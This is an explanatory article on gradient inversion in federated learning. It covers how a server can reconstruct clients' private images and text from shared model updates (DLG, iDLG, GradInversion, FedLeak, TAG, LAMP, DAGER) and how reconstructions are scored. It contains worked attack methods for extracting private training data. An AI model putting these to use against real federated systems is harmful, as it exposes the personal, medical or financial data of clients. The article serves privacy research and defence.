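# Why recovering text from shared gradients differs from recovering images

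## Federated learning, shared gradients and how a language model reads text

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners, called clients, hold. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. They keep their photographs, messages and records, and send a central server only updates to the model, which are long lists of numbers that describe how its settings should change. Gradient inversion reconstructs private data from such an update. Researchers have recovered recognisable photographs this way since about 2019, but text proved harder. For several years, the methods that worked on photographs mostly returned fragments and jumbled words from language models such as BERT. In 2024, a different kind of attack recovered whole groups of sentences word for word.

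McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They motivated it with an image task, predicting which photos a phone's owner will look at again, and a text task, better predicting what someone is typing. Google later trained next-word prediction for its Android keyboard this way. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Apple used the method for Siri's speech recognition, and that groups of hospitals and banks have applied it to medical records and fraud detection. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes a newer use, in which organisations in healthcare, finance or law jointly adapt a language model without showing each other their documents.

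### One round of training

A round starts when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, that is, the values of all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Each chosen client runs the model on its own examples and measures the error with a loss function, a formula that gives a larger number for a worse answer. The client then computes the gradient: for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Moving each parameter a little way against its entry in the gradient reduces the error on that client's data. The client sends the gradient to the server, which averages what it receives and takes one step:

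$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the parameters in round $t$, $g_k$ the gradient from client $k$, $n_k$ the number of examples used to compute it, $n$ the total number of examples across the participating clients, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the step size. McMahan and colleagues named this version FedSGD. The server receives one gradient from each client. It also has the exact parameters at which the client computed that gradient, because it sent them out.

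FedSGD needs many rounds, and phones upload slowly, so FedAvg has each client take several steps between uploads. The client splits its data into batches (groups of examples whose gradients it averages), takes a step after each batch, goes through the data several times and returns the resulting parameters. A client with 64 sentences that uses batches of 16 and makes three passes takes twelve steps. The server can subtract the parameters it sent from those it got back to get the sum of the twelve steps. It doesn't receive the individual steps or the intermediate parameters at which the client computed the last eleven.

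Federated learning leaves the raw data where it is, so *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes it as mitigating privacy risks. McMahan and colleagues argued further that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but the second is an expectation, and they gave an exception to it in a footnote. If a model's input is a plain list of which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. A year later, Phong, Aono and colleagues warned in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017) that gradients from neural networks may also leak local data to the server.

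### Why the gradient depends on the input

The gradient of a single artificial neuron can reveal its input. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of three input numbers $x = (2, -1, 3)$ by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$ (the bias), and outputs the total $z$. Suppose also that the loss changes with $z$ at a rate of 0.5, called the error signal. Raising the first weight slightly raises $z$ by twice as much, because the first input is 2, so the gradient entry for that weight is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The entries for the other two weights are −0.5 and 1.5. Raising the bias raises $z$ by the same amount, so the bias entry equals the error signal, 0.5. Anyone who sees these four numbers can divide the first three by the last to recover (2, −1, 3).

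*Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* credits this observation to Phong and colleagues. It does not hold when the error signal is zero, and *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes a common cause. Many networks pass a neuron's output through a function that turns negative numbers into zero, so an input that puts the neuron below zero contributes nothing to its gradient. Other neurons in the same layer usually respond to that input. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved that one can compute the input to a fully connected layer, in which every neuron takes every input, directly from the gradient if at least one error signal in the layer is non-zero. This holds whatever the rest of the network looks like.

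With several inputs at once the picture blurs. Write the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the layer's outputs as $Y = XW + b$, with $W$ the weights. *SPEAR* (2024) and, for language models, *DAGER* (2024) use the general form of the rule:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = X^{T}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y}$$

The weight gradient is still the input times the error signal, now summed over all the inputs. Adding a second input (0, 4, 1) with error signal 0.25 to the example above changes the weight entries to 1, 0.5 and 1.75 and the bias entry to 0.75. Dividing the weight entries by the bias entry then gives roughly (1.33, 0.67, 2.33), an input that no client ever had. Averaging the two gradients instead of adding them gives the same result, because the factor cancels in the division.

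### A short sentence inside BERT

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. The paper *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how text enters the model, and the sentence "The weather is nice." can illustrate the steps.

First a program cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in the standard English BERT (Devlin and colleagues round this to 30,000). Common words are single tokens, while a rarer one such as "tutorials" becomes "tutor" plus "ials". The full stop is also a token, and the program adds a classification marker at the start and a separator marker at the end, so the sentence becomes seven tokens. At this stage each token is only a number, its position in the vocabulary.

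The model then looks up each number in its embedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token in all later arithmetic. In the base-sized BERT, the table has 768 columns, and this number is the model's hidden dimension, $d$. The entries are decimal numbers adjusted during training, but the table has only 30,522 rows, so a vector halfway between the rows for "nice" and "good" does not represent any token.

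BERT adds a position embedding to each token's embedding. This is another vector of 768 numbers, different for each place in the sequence. (A third vector marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two paired sentences.) BERT gets word order only from the position embeddings. Without them, its attention layers would give "nice" the same vector in "the weather is nice" and "is the nice weather".

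The token vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer multiplies every vector by three weight matrices to produce a "query", a "key" and a "value" for that token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the first token's new vector. This process, called attention, lets the vector for "nice" carry information about "weather". A small network then transforms each vector separately. If the task is to classify the sentence, a final layer converts the classification marker's final vector into a probability for each label.

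The three matrices are linear layers, so the formula above applies to them, with the seven token vectors as the rows of $X$. A single sentence is therefore already a group of inputs, and the division that exactly recovers a single input returns a blend of the seven tokens, even when the client's gradient comes from that sentence alone. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Decepticons* about sequences of 512 tokens, noting that experience with images suggests a gradient averaged over 512 images would be impossible to invert.

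BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, so the gradient for "The weather is nice." has about 110 million entries, while the embeddings contain 7 × 768 = 5,376 unknown numbers. This surplus of equations helps the attacker, but Geiping and colleagues caution against judging the difficulty by this count alone. The difficulty also depends on how nonlinear the relation between input and gradient is, and on how much a small mismatch in the gradient can change the answer.

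### Pixels and tokens

A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels reaches an image classifier as 3,072 numbers, three brightness values per pixel, with no lookup table in between. A stored image is also discrete, since each value usually has only 256 levels, but the levels lie on a scale and neighbouring ones look the same, so an attacker can treat brightness as continuous and round at the end. Token numbers have no such scale, and adjacent entries in the vocabulary may be unrelated. The grid also fixes where each pixel goes, whereas an attacker recovering text has to find both the words and their order.

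When Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) extended their attack from photographs to BERT in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, they could not adjust words gradually as they had pixels. They adjusted made-up embeddings instead, then replaced each one with the closest row of the embedding matrix. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) still describes this as the basic method for text, which more recent attacks improve on.

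The finite vocabulary also helps the attacker, as Fowl and colleagues point out, because the text can contain only tokens from a known list. But there are about 2.6 × 10²² possible sequences of just five tokens, far too many to try them all.

### Encoders, decoders and the training task

BERT is an encoder, which computes each token's vector from the whole sentence. GPT-2, the other model that recurs in this literature, is a decoder, which computes each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it. In "The weather is nice.", for example, a decoder's vector for "weather" is the same whatever comes next. An attacker can therefore check the beginning of a guess against a decoder's gradient without knowing the rest, which is impossible with an encoder.

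The client's training task also affects how easily an attacker can recover text. BERT's original training hides 15% of the tokens and trains the model to predict them from the rest, while GPT-2 is trained to predict each next token. In both cases error signals arise at many positions, and the correct answers are words from the private text. In sentence classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, the error signal starts from a single vector and a single label, which may have only two possible values. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022) note in *LAMP* that the masked-word task gives an attacker strictly more information than two-way classification, and *DAGER* likewise treats classification as the harder target. Zhu and colleagues tested their text attack on masked words, while most of the results in the two later papers are for classification, so scores from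 one setting are a poor guide to the other.

### What the attacker knows and may do

The usual attacker in this research is an honest-but-curious server. As Geiping and colleagues define it, the server may store and analyse the update from each individual client, but may not interfere with training, change the model's design or send out parameters other than those of the real shared model. It knows the model's design and parameters and, for a language model, the vocabulary and embedding matrix. It tries to recover a client's data from that client's gradient.

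Experiments often give the attacker a little more information. Balunović and colleagues assume that the attacker knows each sentence's label and length, arguing that it could otherwise run the attack for every combination. This takes little compute for one sentence with two possible labels, but more as sentences are added.

Some real systems do not give the server each client's gradient. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the combined update from many clients, which Google has used to train its keyboard models. Daly and colleagues describe Google's newest system, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients, and only programs listed in a public log can process that data, inside secure hardware. Clients can also be attackers. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during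 Federated Learning*, one client reconstructs other clients' text from the aggregated updates. A malicious server that sends out altered parameters can extract far more text, up to tens of thousands of tokens in the attack by Fowl and colleagues.

Under the honest-but-curious rules, Geiping and colleagues recovered photographs from the gradients of ResNet-152, a deep image classifier. They used gradient matching, which adjusts a made-up input until its gradient resembles the observed one. Results varied from picture to picture, but the better ones are recognisable, even where an animal has shifted or appears twice. Balunović and colleagues ran TAG, a gradient-matching attack from 2021, on BERT with a line from a film review: "a well-made and often lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship". It returned "the friendship taken and lovely a made often depiction of well mysteries". Eleven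 of those twelve words belong to the review, but their order is scrambled.

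## How images are recovered from gradients

Gradient matching was first used on photographs. An attacker who has the shared model can compute the gradient for any image, so they can test a guess at a client's image without seeing it, by comparing the two gradients. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues turned this test into a search procedure, Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), and most later image attacks change one or more of its steps.

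### Adjusting a guess until its gradient fits

The attacker starts with a dummy image of random noise and a random dummy label. They run both through the model and compute the dummy gradient, which is what a client holding this pair would have sent. Then they measure the squared distance between the dummy gradient and the real one, work out for every pixel whether a little more or less brightness would shrink that distance, and shift all the pixels accordingly. The dummy label is a list of adjustable scores, one per class, and it changes in the same way. The attacker repeats this hundreds of times. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters, whereas here the parameters stay fixed and the data move. In symbols, the attacker looks for

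$$x'^{*}, y'^{*} = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \frac{\partial \ell(F(x', W), y')}{\partial W} - \nabla W \right\|^2$$

where $F$ is the model, $W$ its parameters, $\ell$ the loss, $\nabla W$ the gradient the client sent, and $x'$ and $y'$ the dummy image and label.

A model with a single weight shows how the search works. It multiplies a one-pixel image $x$ by a weight $w = 1$, and its loss is ½(wx − y)² with a known label $y = 1$. The gradient for the weight is (wx − y)x, so a private pixel of 3 gives a gradient of 6. An attacker who guesses 2 gets a dummy gradient of 2, at a squared distance of 16 from the true gradient. The dummy gradient rises three times as fast as the guess there, so raising the guess reduces the distance. One gradient descent step with a step size of 0.02 raises the guess to 2.48, where the squared distance is about 5.4, and further steps take it to 3.

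If the attacker's guess starts at 0, it moves the other way and ends at −2, which also gives a gradient of 6. Brightness cannot be negative, so −2 cannot be the true pixel. If the model also had a bias, the bias entry of the gradient would rule out −2 as well, because it would be 2 for the true pixel and −3 for the false one.

The "three times as fast" in this example is a second derivative, because a gradient is already a rate of change and the attacker needs to know how that rate responds to each pixel. This caused trouble with ReLU, the common function that turns negative numbers into zero, because its slope jumps abruptly. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, in ResNet-56, the image classifier they attacked. They also removed the network's strides, which shrink the image by skipping positions. All their networks were untrained, with random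 parameters.

Under these conditions the attack worked very well on small pictures from four collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-100), house numbers (SVHN) and faces (LFW). With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error stayed below 0.03 on all four, while an earlier attack that used an image generator had errors above 0.2. An error of 0.03 would mean a typical pixel was off by about a sixth of the scale, but Zhu and colleagues describe the recovered images as almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels. Digits on a clean background were the easiest to recover, and faces took more iterations.

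Recovering a batch of images took longer than recovering one. The average gradient of eight images does not depend on their order, so eight dummy images can match the originals in any of 40,320 orders, and the search shifts between these orders. Zhu and colleagues got it to converge by updating one dummy image at a time. Larger batches still needed more iterations, and the largest batch they tried had eight images.

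### Better searches and image priors

DLG often recovered the wrong label, which spoiled the image as well. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the attacker can read the label directly from the gradient. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.2 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for ship. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error signal at each output is the probability, minus one for the right class, so here the signals are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The gradient for the weights leading to each output is that signal times the inputs to the last layer. These inputs cannot be negative after a ReLU or sigmoid, so only the weights for "cat" have negative gradient entries.

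This rule found the right label in all 1,000 runs on each of three image datasets, while DLG found it in 89.9% of runs on MNIST, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on LFW. For one face image, knowing the label reduced the iterations needed to reach similar quality from 200 to 90. The rule needs the gradient of a single example, because in a batch the positive gradient values from some images can cancel the negative ones from others.

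Geiping and colleagues changed the measure of distance. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already handles an image, while its direction shows how learning from the image would change the model's predictions. They compared directions only, and minimised

$$1 - \frac{\langle g(x),\, g \rangle}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g\|} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x), \qquad x \in [0,1]^n$$

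where $g$ is the observed gradient, $g(x)$ the gradient of the candidate image $x$, and $\alpha$ a weight. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The last term is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is a prior, a piece of knowledge about natural images that helps the attacker choose among candidates. Photographs consist mostly of smooth areas with relatively few edges, so random noise has a far higher total variation than a real picture. Limiting $x$ to the range of possible brightness is an even simpler prior, and it removes false answers like the −2 in the example above.

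They also replaced L-BFGS, the optimiser that DLG used, with Adam, the standard one for training neural networks. They ran the comparison on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR) in decibels, a logarithmic measure on which higher means a closer copy.

| Network under attack | Squared distance, L-BFGS | Cosine distance, total variation, Adam |
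|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network, untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| Small smooth network, trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The older method recovers images almost perfectly in the setting it was designed for but fails outside it. The newer method never matches that accuracy, but it produces recognisable images in all four cases.

Total variation contributed little to that improvement. In a separate test on ten CIFAR-10 images, removing it lowered the score only from 20.12 to 19.96 decibels, well within the margin of error. Going back to squared distance lowered the score by about 5 decibels, and going back to L-BFGS lowered it by 15.

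Priors mattered more for large pictures. Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, attacked batches of 8 to 48 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Their method, GradInversion, uses the statistics stored in batch-normalisation layers. These layers rescale the values inside an image classifier by their mean and variance over the current batch, and they keep running averages of both from training. GradInversion adds a penalty for every layer $l$ at which the candidate images have unusual statistics:

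$$\mathcal{R}_{BN}(\hat{x}) = \sum_l \|\mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{BN}_l(\text{mean})\|_2 + \sum_l \|\sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{BN}_l(\text{variance})\|_2$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the mean and variance that the candidates produce at that layer. Image classifiers often have such layers throughout, so the stored numbers summarise what edges, textures and larger shapes look like in ordinary photographs. BERT has no comparable summary because it normalises each token's vector separately and stores no dataset averages.

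GradInversion also runs several searches from different random noise. The results tend to show the same object in slightly different places, because a convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and so responds to a pattern wherever it occurs. The attack aligns the results, averages them and pulls each search towards the average. Averaging works here because two shifted pictures of a dog can be lined up and blended into one.

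Yin and colleagues added these parts one at a time on batches of eight images and scored the results by LPIPS, a perceptual distance where lower is better. Random noise scored 1.351. Matching the gradient alone lowered the score to 0.919, but features of one image leaked into another. Adding priors on realism, including the batch statistics, lowered it to 0.655, and combining the searches lowered it to 0.484. On the same task, the method of Geiping and colleagues scored 0.749 and DLG scored 1.319, barely better than noise. In batches of 48, about 28% of the reconstructions were still closer to their own original than to any other picture in the dataset.

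Later attacks use more knowledge about images. The attacker can take a pretrained generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and search over that list instead of the pixels. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies this to vision transformers, image models built from attention layers like BERT's, in a setting where clients train only small added matrices. The generator greatly reduces the number of unknowns, but it can return a convincing picture that the client never had. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, classify this kind of search as recovering the meaning of an image rather than the original.

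In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network on public images to turn gradients into pictures without gradient matching. An attack with a generator still did better on undefended CIFAR-10 gradients, which they attributed to its closer fit to image data.

### Why continuous brightness helps

All of these searches require the attacker to be able to change a pixel by a small amount. As Wu and colleagues point out, the matching objective for images is differentiable, so the attacker can follow its slope.

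Similar images have similar gradients, so a search that comes close to the right image gets a signal that it is close. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to true images, changing each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness steps, and the gradients moved by less than 0.1. The attack they examined for comparison had stalled at a distance of 0.15 to 0.2.

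Neighbouring pixels also carry much of the same information. If the gradient gives little information about one patch of sky, a total variation penalty can fill it in from the patches around it. Word embeddings can't be filled in this way, because adjacent words need not have similar embeddings.

An image attack can expose someone even when it partly fails. When Geiping and colleagues averaged the gradients of 100 CIFAR-100 images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but the five best still showed what was in the originals. Because reconstruction quality varied across the batch, an average score could look reassuring even when a few clients' pictures were recognisable.

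### Where matching breaks down

Some of the early success came from information that federated learning does not require clients to share. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that the code of Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker the private images' labels and exact batch-normalisation statistics.

Huang and colleagues then tested the attack without access to the private statistics. Replacing them with averages over all the training data gave poor pictures. Inferring the private statistics during the search worked better on a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, though some detail was lost. For a single ImageNet photograph, even the improved attack produced no recognisable image.

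GradInversion also depends on exact statistics, though less severely. Its main results assume that these are available, which Yin and colleagues justify by noting that some distributed training systems share them. With only the averages stored in the network, its LPIPS score on eight images worsened from 0.484 to 0.633.

Labels are harder to recover when the gradient comes from a batch of images. Yin and colleagues extended the sign rule by taking the classes with the most negative gradient entries, and recovered about 98% of the labels in batches of 96 ImageNet images. Their method assumes that no two images share a label, which is plausible with 1,000 classes and a small batch but impossible for a batch of 16 drawn from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues found that the quality of the recovered images dropped when the attacker had to search for labels and images together on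 such a batch.

Larger batches make images harder to recover, even when both assumptions hold. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues measured an average LPIPS distance of 0.19 for a single image and 0.45 for batches of 16 and 32. Reconstructions from the larger batches still resembled the originals, and the researchers concluded that batches smaller than 32 are unsafe. Guo and colleagues derived an upper bound on reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the product of batch size and pixel values per image. At the same batch size, the bound is seven times as large for 224-by-224 images as for 32-by-32 ones. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped matching objective with a single minimum, which deep networks do not have, so the formula is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

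The effect of training is less clear. Zhu and colleagues stated that DLG could work at any stage of training, but they tested it only on random parameters, and it does badly on trained ones, as the table above shows. Guo and colleagues explain that a trained network tends to produce similar gradients for different images, which makes the images harder to tell apart. Yet Geiping and colleagues found that images recovered from a trained ResNet looked better than those from an untrained one, despite having lower PSNR. Yin and colleagues also got better reconstructions from a ResNet-50 with stronger features (an LPIPS of 0.484) than from one with standard training (0.584). Training makes gradients smaller and less distinctive, but it also gives the network better features for representing images, which the attacker can use.

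### Image recovery in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers held quite different views of how serious this threat was. Guo and colleagues tested the main families of attack and judged gradient matching the most practical, since it needs only what the server already has, but they found its results unsatisfactory. They also tested attacks on clients who fine-tune only a small part of a large pretrained model, now a common setup in federated learning. These attacks did fairly well on low-resolution images and poorly on ImageNet. *ARES* (2026) likewise describes matching with image priors as effective mostly for small batches and simple datasets, because the contributions of different images become harder to separate as the batch grows.

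Fan and colleagues argued that the attacks had been failing for a fixable reason. Many researchers had blamed noisy reconstructions on ambiguity, meaning that many wrong images might produce nearly the right gradient. Yin and colleagues, for instance, called the problem under-constrained. Fan and colleagues counted 4.9 million parameters in a small ResNet, against about 100,000 unknown pixels for a batch of 128 MNIST digits, and concluded that a second solution is very unlikely. A count like this cannot prove that the solution is unique, because of the nonlinearity that Geiping and colleagues described. The measurement with added noise is stronger evidence, because a search that stops at a gradient distance of 0.2 has stopped early rather than found a rival solution.

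FedLeak makes two changes to the search for an image whose gradient matches the shared one. It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values. It also computes each update from two nearby points, the current guess and one slightly further along, which damps steps that would overshoot. The server gets no batch statistics or generator.

On CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 and a pretrained network, FedLeak reached a PSNR of 23.06, while iDLG, GradInversion and the method of Geiping and colleagues reached between 9.9 and 11.3. On ImageNet it scored 20.07 for batches of 16 and 19.01 for batches of 64, so quality fell slowly with batch size. A run of 10,000 iterations took about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the first 1,000 iterations recovered most of the content.

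Harder conditions still reduced the quality of reconstructions. For microscope images of lung and colon tissue, which are full of fine structure, reconstructions from batches of 32 scored 17.73 with a pretrained network, 19.62 with a randomly initialised one and 15.64 with a vision transformer. When each client took twelve training steps before sending its update, the score for batches of 16 fell from 18.40 to 13.55. In that setting, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of the reconstructions clearly showed the same content as the originals, compared with 0.35% for a rival attack that used a generator. Recovering one image in five is a serious leak for medical data, though the results are far from the near-perfect copies of 2019.

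Other researchers have improved the priors instead of the search. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, credit recent gains in quality and scale to generative models, including diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise.

A separate line of work recovers images exactly, without matching, by using the division that reveals a single neuron's input. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, look for first-layer neurons that only one image in the batch activated. For these neurons, the division returns that image exactly. A further calculation on the bias entries identifies the image's label and confirms that the image is genuine. The attacker can then compute the image's contribution to the gradient and subtract it.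 This leaves some other neurons with only one remaining image, so the attacker divides again, and repeating these steps can recover the whole batch.

Guo and colleagues had attributed closed-form attacks of this kind to malicious servers, which clients could detect. But Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128 with only an honest-but-curious server. The earlier exact attack SPEAR reached batches of about 25, and its successor SPEAR++ about 65. These figures hold for networks whose first layer is fully connected and followed by ReLU. Geiping and colleagues noted in 2020 that image classifiers rarely start that way.

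## How recovered text and images are compared with the originals

Researchers score an attack by running it on data they already have and comparing its output with the original. For images, they usually report the pixel error or how similar the two pictures look. For text, they count the tokens and token sequences that the two versions share. These scores are hard to compare between images and text. A photograph that is slightly wrong at every pixel can still show the same face, but a sentence with 90% of its tokens right can contain the wrong phone number.

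### Measures for images

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. PSNR, the decibel score used above, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here $x_i$ is a pixel value in the original, $\hat{x}_i$ is the corresponding value in the reconstruction, $n$ is the number of values, and $M$ is the largest possible value (255 or 1, depending on the scale). Raising PSNR by 10 decibels means reducing MSE to a tenth.

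Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to a photograph with brightness from 0 to 255 gives an MSE of 25 and a PSNR of about 34 decibels. Most pixels are off by a few steps, and a viewer can still make out everything in the picture. Zhu and colleagues gave an MSE limit of 0.03 with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, which corresponds to only about 15 decibels. FedLeak's PSNR of 23 decibels on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a typical error of about 18 steps out of 255.

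Both measures compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same place, so a small shift can greatly worsen the score. If a picture consists of alternating black and white columns one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel makes every value wrong and lowers the PSNR to 0, although the two pictures look the same. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) found this problem with ImageNet photographs in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*. One attack recovered a dog whose head had moved to the left, and the pixel error was high even though the picture looked similar to the original.

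The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures instead of single pixels:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The means $\mu$ represent brightness, the variances $\sigma^2$ contrast and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ shared structure. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. LPIPS, the perceptual distance used for GradInversion above, runs both pictures through a pretrained image network and measures the distance between their internal features. According to *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026), LPIPS matches human judgement of similarity better than the traditional measures.

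Similarity measures do not fully capture privacy leaks. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) asked people whether they could recognise the content of reconstructed images. Five annotators judged each image, and the majority decided. The researchers then ranked 14 classifiers by how much they leaked, once using the annotators' judgements and once using each measure. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs, as expected by chance. On CIFAR-100, SSIM reached 0.29 and LPIPS 0.40, which means LPIPS ordered about 70% of the pairs as people did. The best result, 0.56, came from a measure that compares whole sets of images instead of each reconstruction with its original.

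Sun and colleagues trained a measure called SemSim on the annotators' answers, and it agreed with people much better. They also had an image classifier name the content of each reconstruction. A classifier with 82% accuracy on ordinary test images gave a correlation of 0.70, and one with 65% accuracy gave 0.50.

This definition of a leak is open to question. For CIFAR-100, the annotators chose the object's class from a list of 20, so a picture counted as leaked if people could see that it showed, say, a rabbit. An attacker can often read the class directly from the gradient, as iDLG does, and then learns little from a picture that shows only the class. For faces, the annotators judged whether two pictures showed the same person, which is much closer to what a client would worry about.

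### Measures for text

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TAG*, brought numerical scores to text attacks, where earlier work had only printed recovered sentences next to the originals. Their recover rate is the percentage of the original's tokens that the attack found. They also used ROUGE, a family of scores that researchers had developed for judging machine-written summaries. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single tokens, ROUGE-2 in pairs of adjacent tokens, and ROUGE-L in the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. In the balanced form that most papers on gradient inversion use,

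$$\mathrm{ROUGE}\text{-}n = \frac{2\,O_n}{T_n(x)+T_n(\hat{x})}, \qquad \mathrm{ROUGE}\text{-}\mathrm{L} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(x,\hat{x})}{|x|+|\hat{x}|}$$

where $O_n$ is the number of runs of $n$ adjacent tokens that the original $x$ and the recovered text $\hat{x}$ share, $T_n$ is the number of such runs in one text, and $|x|$ is the length of $x$. Scores go from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply them by 100.

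If the original is "the cat chased the mouse" and the recovered text is "the mouse chased the cat", the meaning is reversed, but both contain the same five words, so ROUGE-1 is 1.0. Each has four pairs of adjacent words and three of them match ("the cat", "chased the" and "the mouse"), so ROUGE-2 is 0.75. The longest common subsequence is "the … chased the", which has three words, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 3 / (5 + 5) = 0.6.

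The table adds three other cases: TAG's version of the film-review line quoted earlier, a made-up message with one wrong digit, and TAG's version of an Enron email, printed in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Gao and colleagues, 2022). The table quotes only the first words of the review line and the email, but the scores cover the whole sentences, including the last word of the email, which TAG also got wrong. The scores count each word and each digit as one token and ignore punctuation.

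| Original | Recovered | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat chased the mouse | the mouse chased the cat | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| a well-made and often lovely … | the friendship taken and lovely … | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| call Maria on 5550172 | call Maria on 5550178 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| We should not transfer any funds … | We should transfer any funds not … | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

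The text with the wrong phone number has the highest ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L in the table because all but one of its tokens are correct and in order. In the Enron email, TAG moved the word "not", which turned a ban on a transfer into something close to an instruction to make one. ROUGE-2 separates the scrambled film review from the other three far more clearly than ROUGE-1 does, so a high ROUGE-1 with a low ROUGE-2 usually means that an attack recovered the words but not their order.

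Gupta and colleagues added the named entity recovery ratio, the share of names, places, dates and similar items in the original that the attack recovers perfectly. The ratio depends on which items the software marks as entities. For the message to Maria, it is 0.5 if the software marks both the name and the number, and 1 if it marks only the name.

The strictest measure is exact sentence recovery, the share of original sentences that the attack reproduces token for token. It is zero in all four rows of the table.

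### Wrong pixels and wrong tokens

Deng and colleagues argued that text is harder to attack than images partly because it tolerates fewer errors. People overlook wrong pixel values, but a slightly wrong token number usually produces an unrelated word. The valuable part of an image covers a whole region, while a name or a time may sit in a few tokens that the attacker must recover exactly. They added that there are more possible tokens for each position in a sentence than possible values for each pixel.

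A token position has more possible values than one colour channel of a pixel, but a whole photograph has far more possible values than a short sentence. Encoding any sequence of seven BERT tokens takes about 104 bits, while a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576. If difficulty depended only on the number of possible inputs, short sentences would be far easier to recover than small photographs.

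Gradient matching on text adjusts embeddings rather than token numbers, and a final step replaces each finished embedding with the closest row of the embedding matrix. If that row is the right one, the replacement removes any remaining error. If another row is closer, the whole token is wrong, and nothing in the output marks it as wrong. Errors in a photograph grow gradually instead, and even a small one would leave a trace in every pixel.

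The argument is strongest for names, numbers and negations, but even there a near miss can help an attacker. An attacker who suspects that one digit of a recovered seven-digit phone number is wrong has only 63 other numbers to try, instead of ten million.

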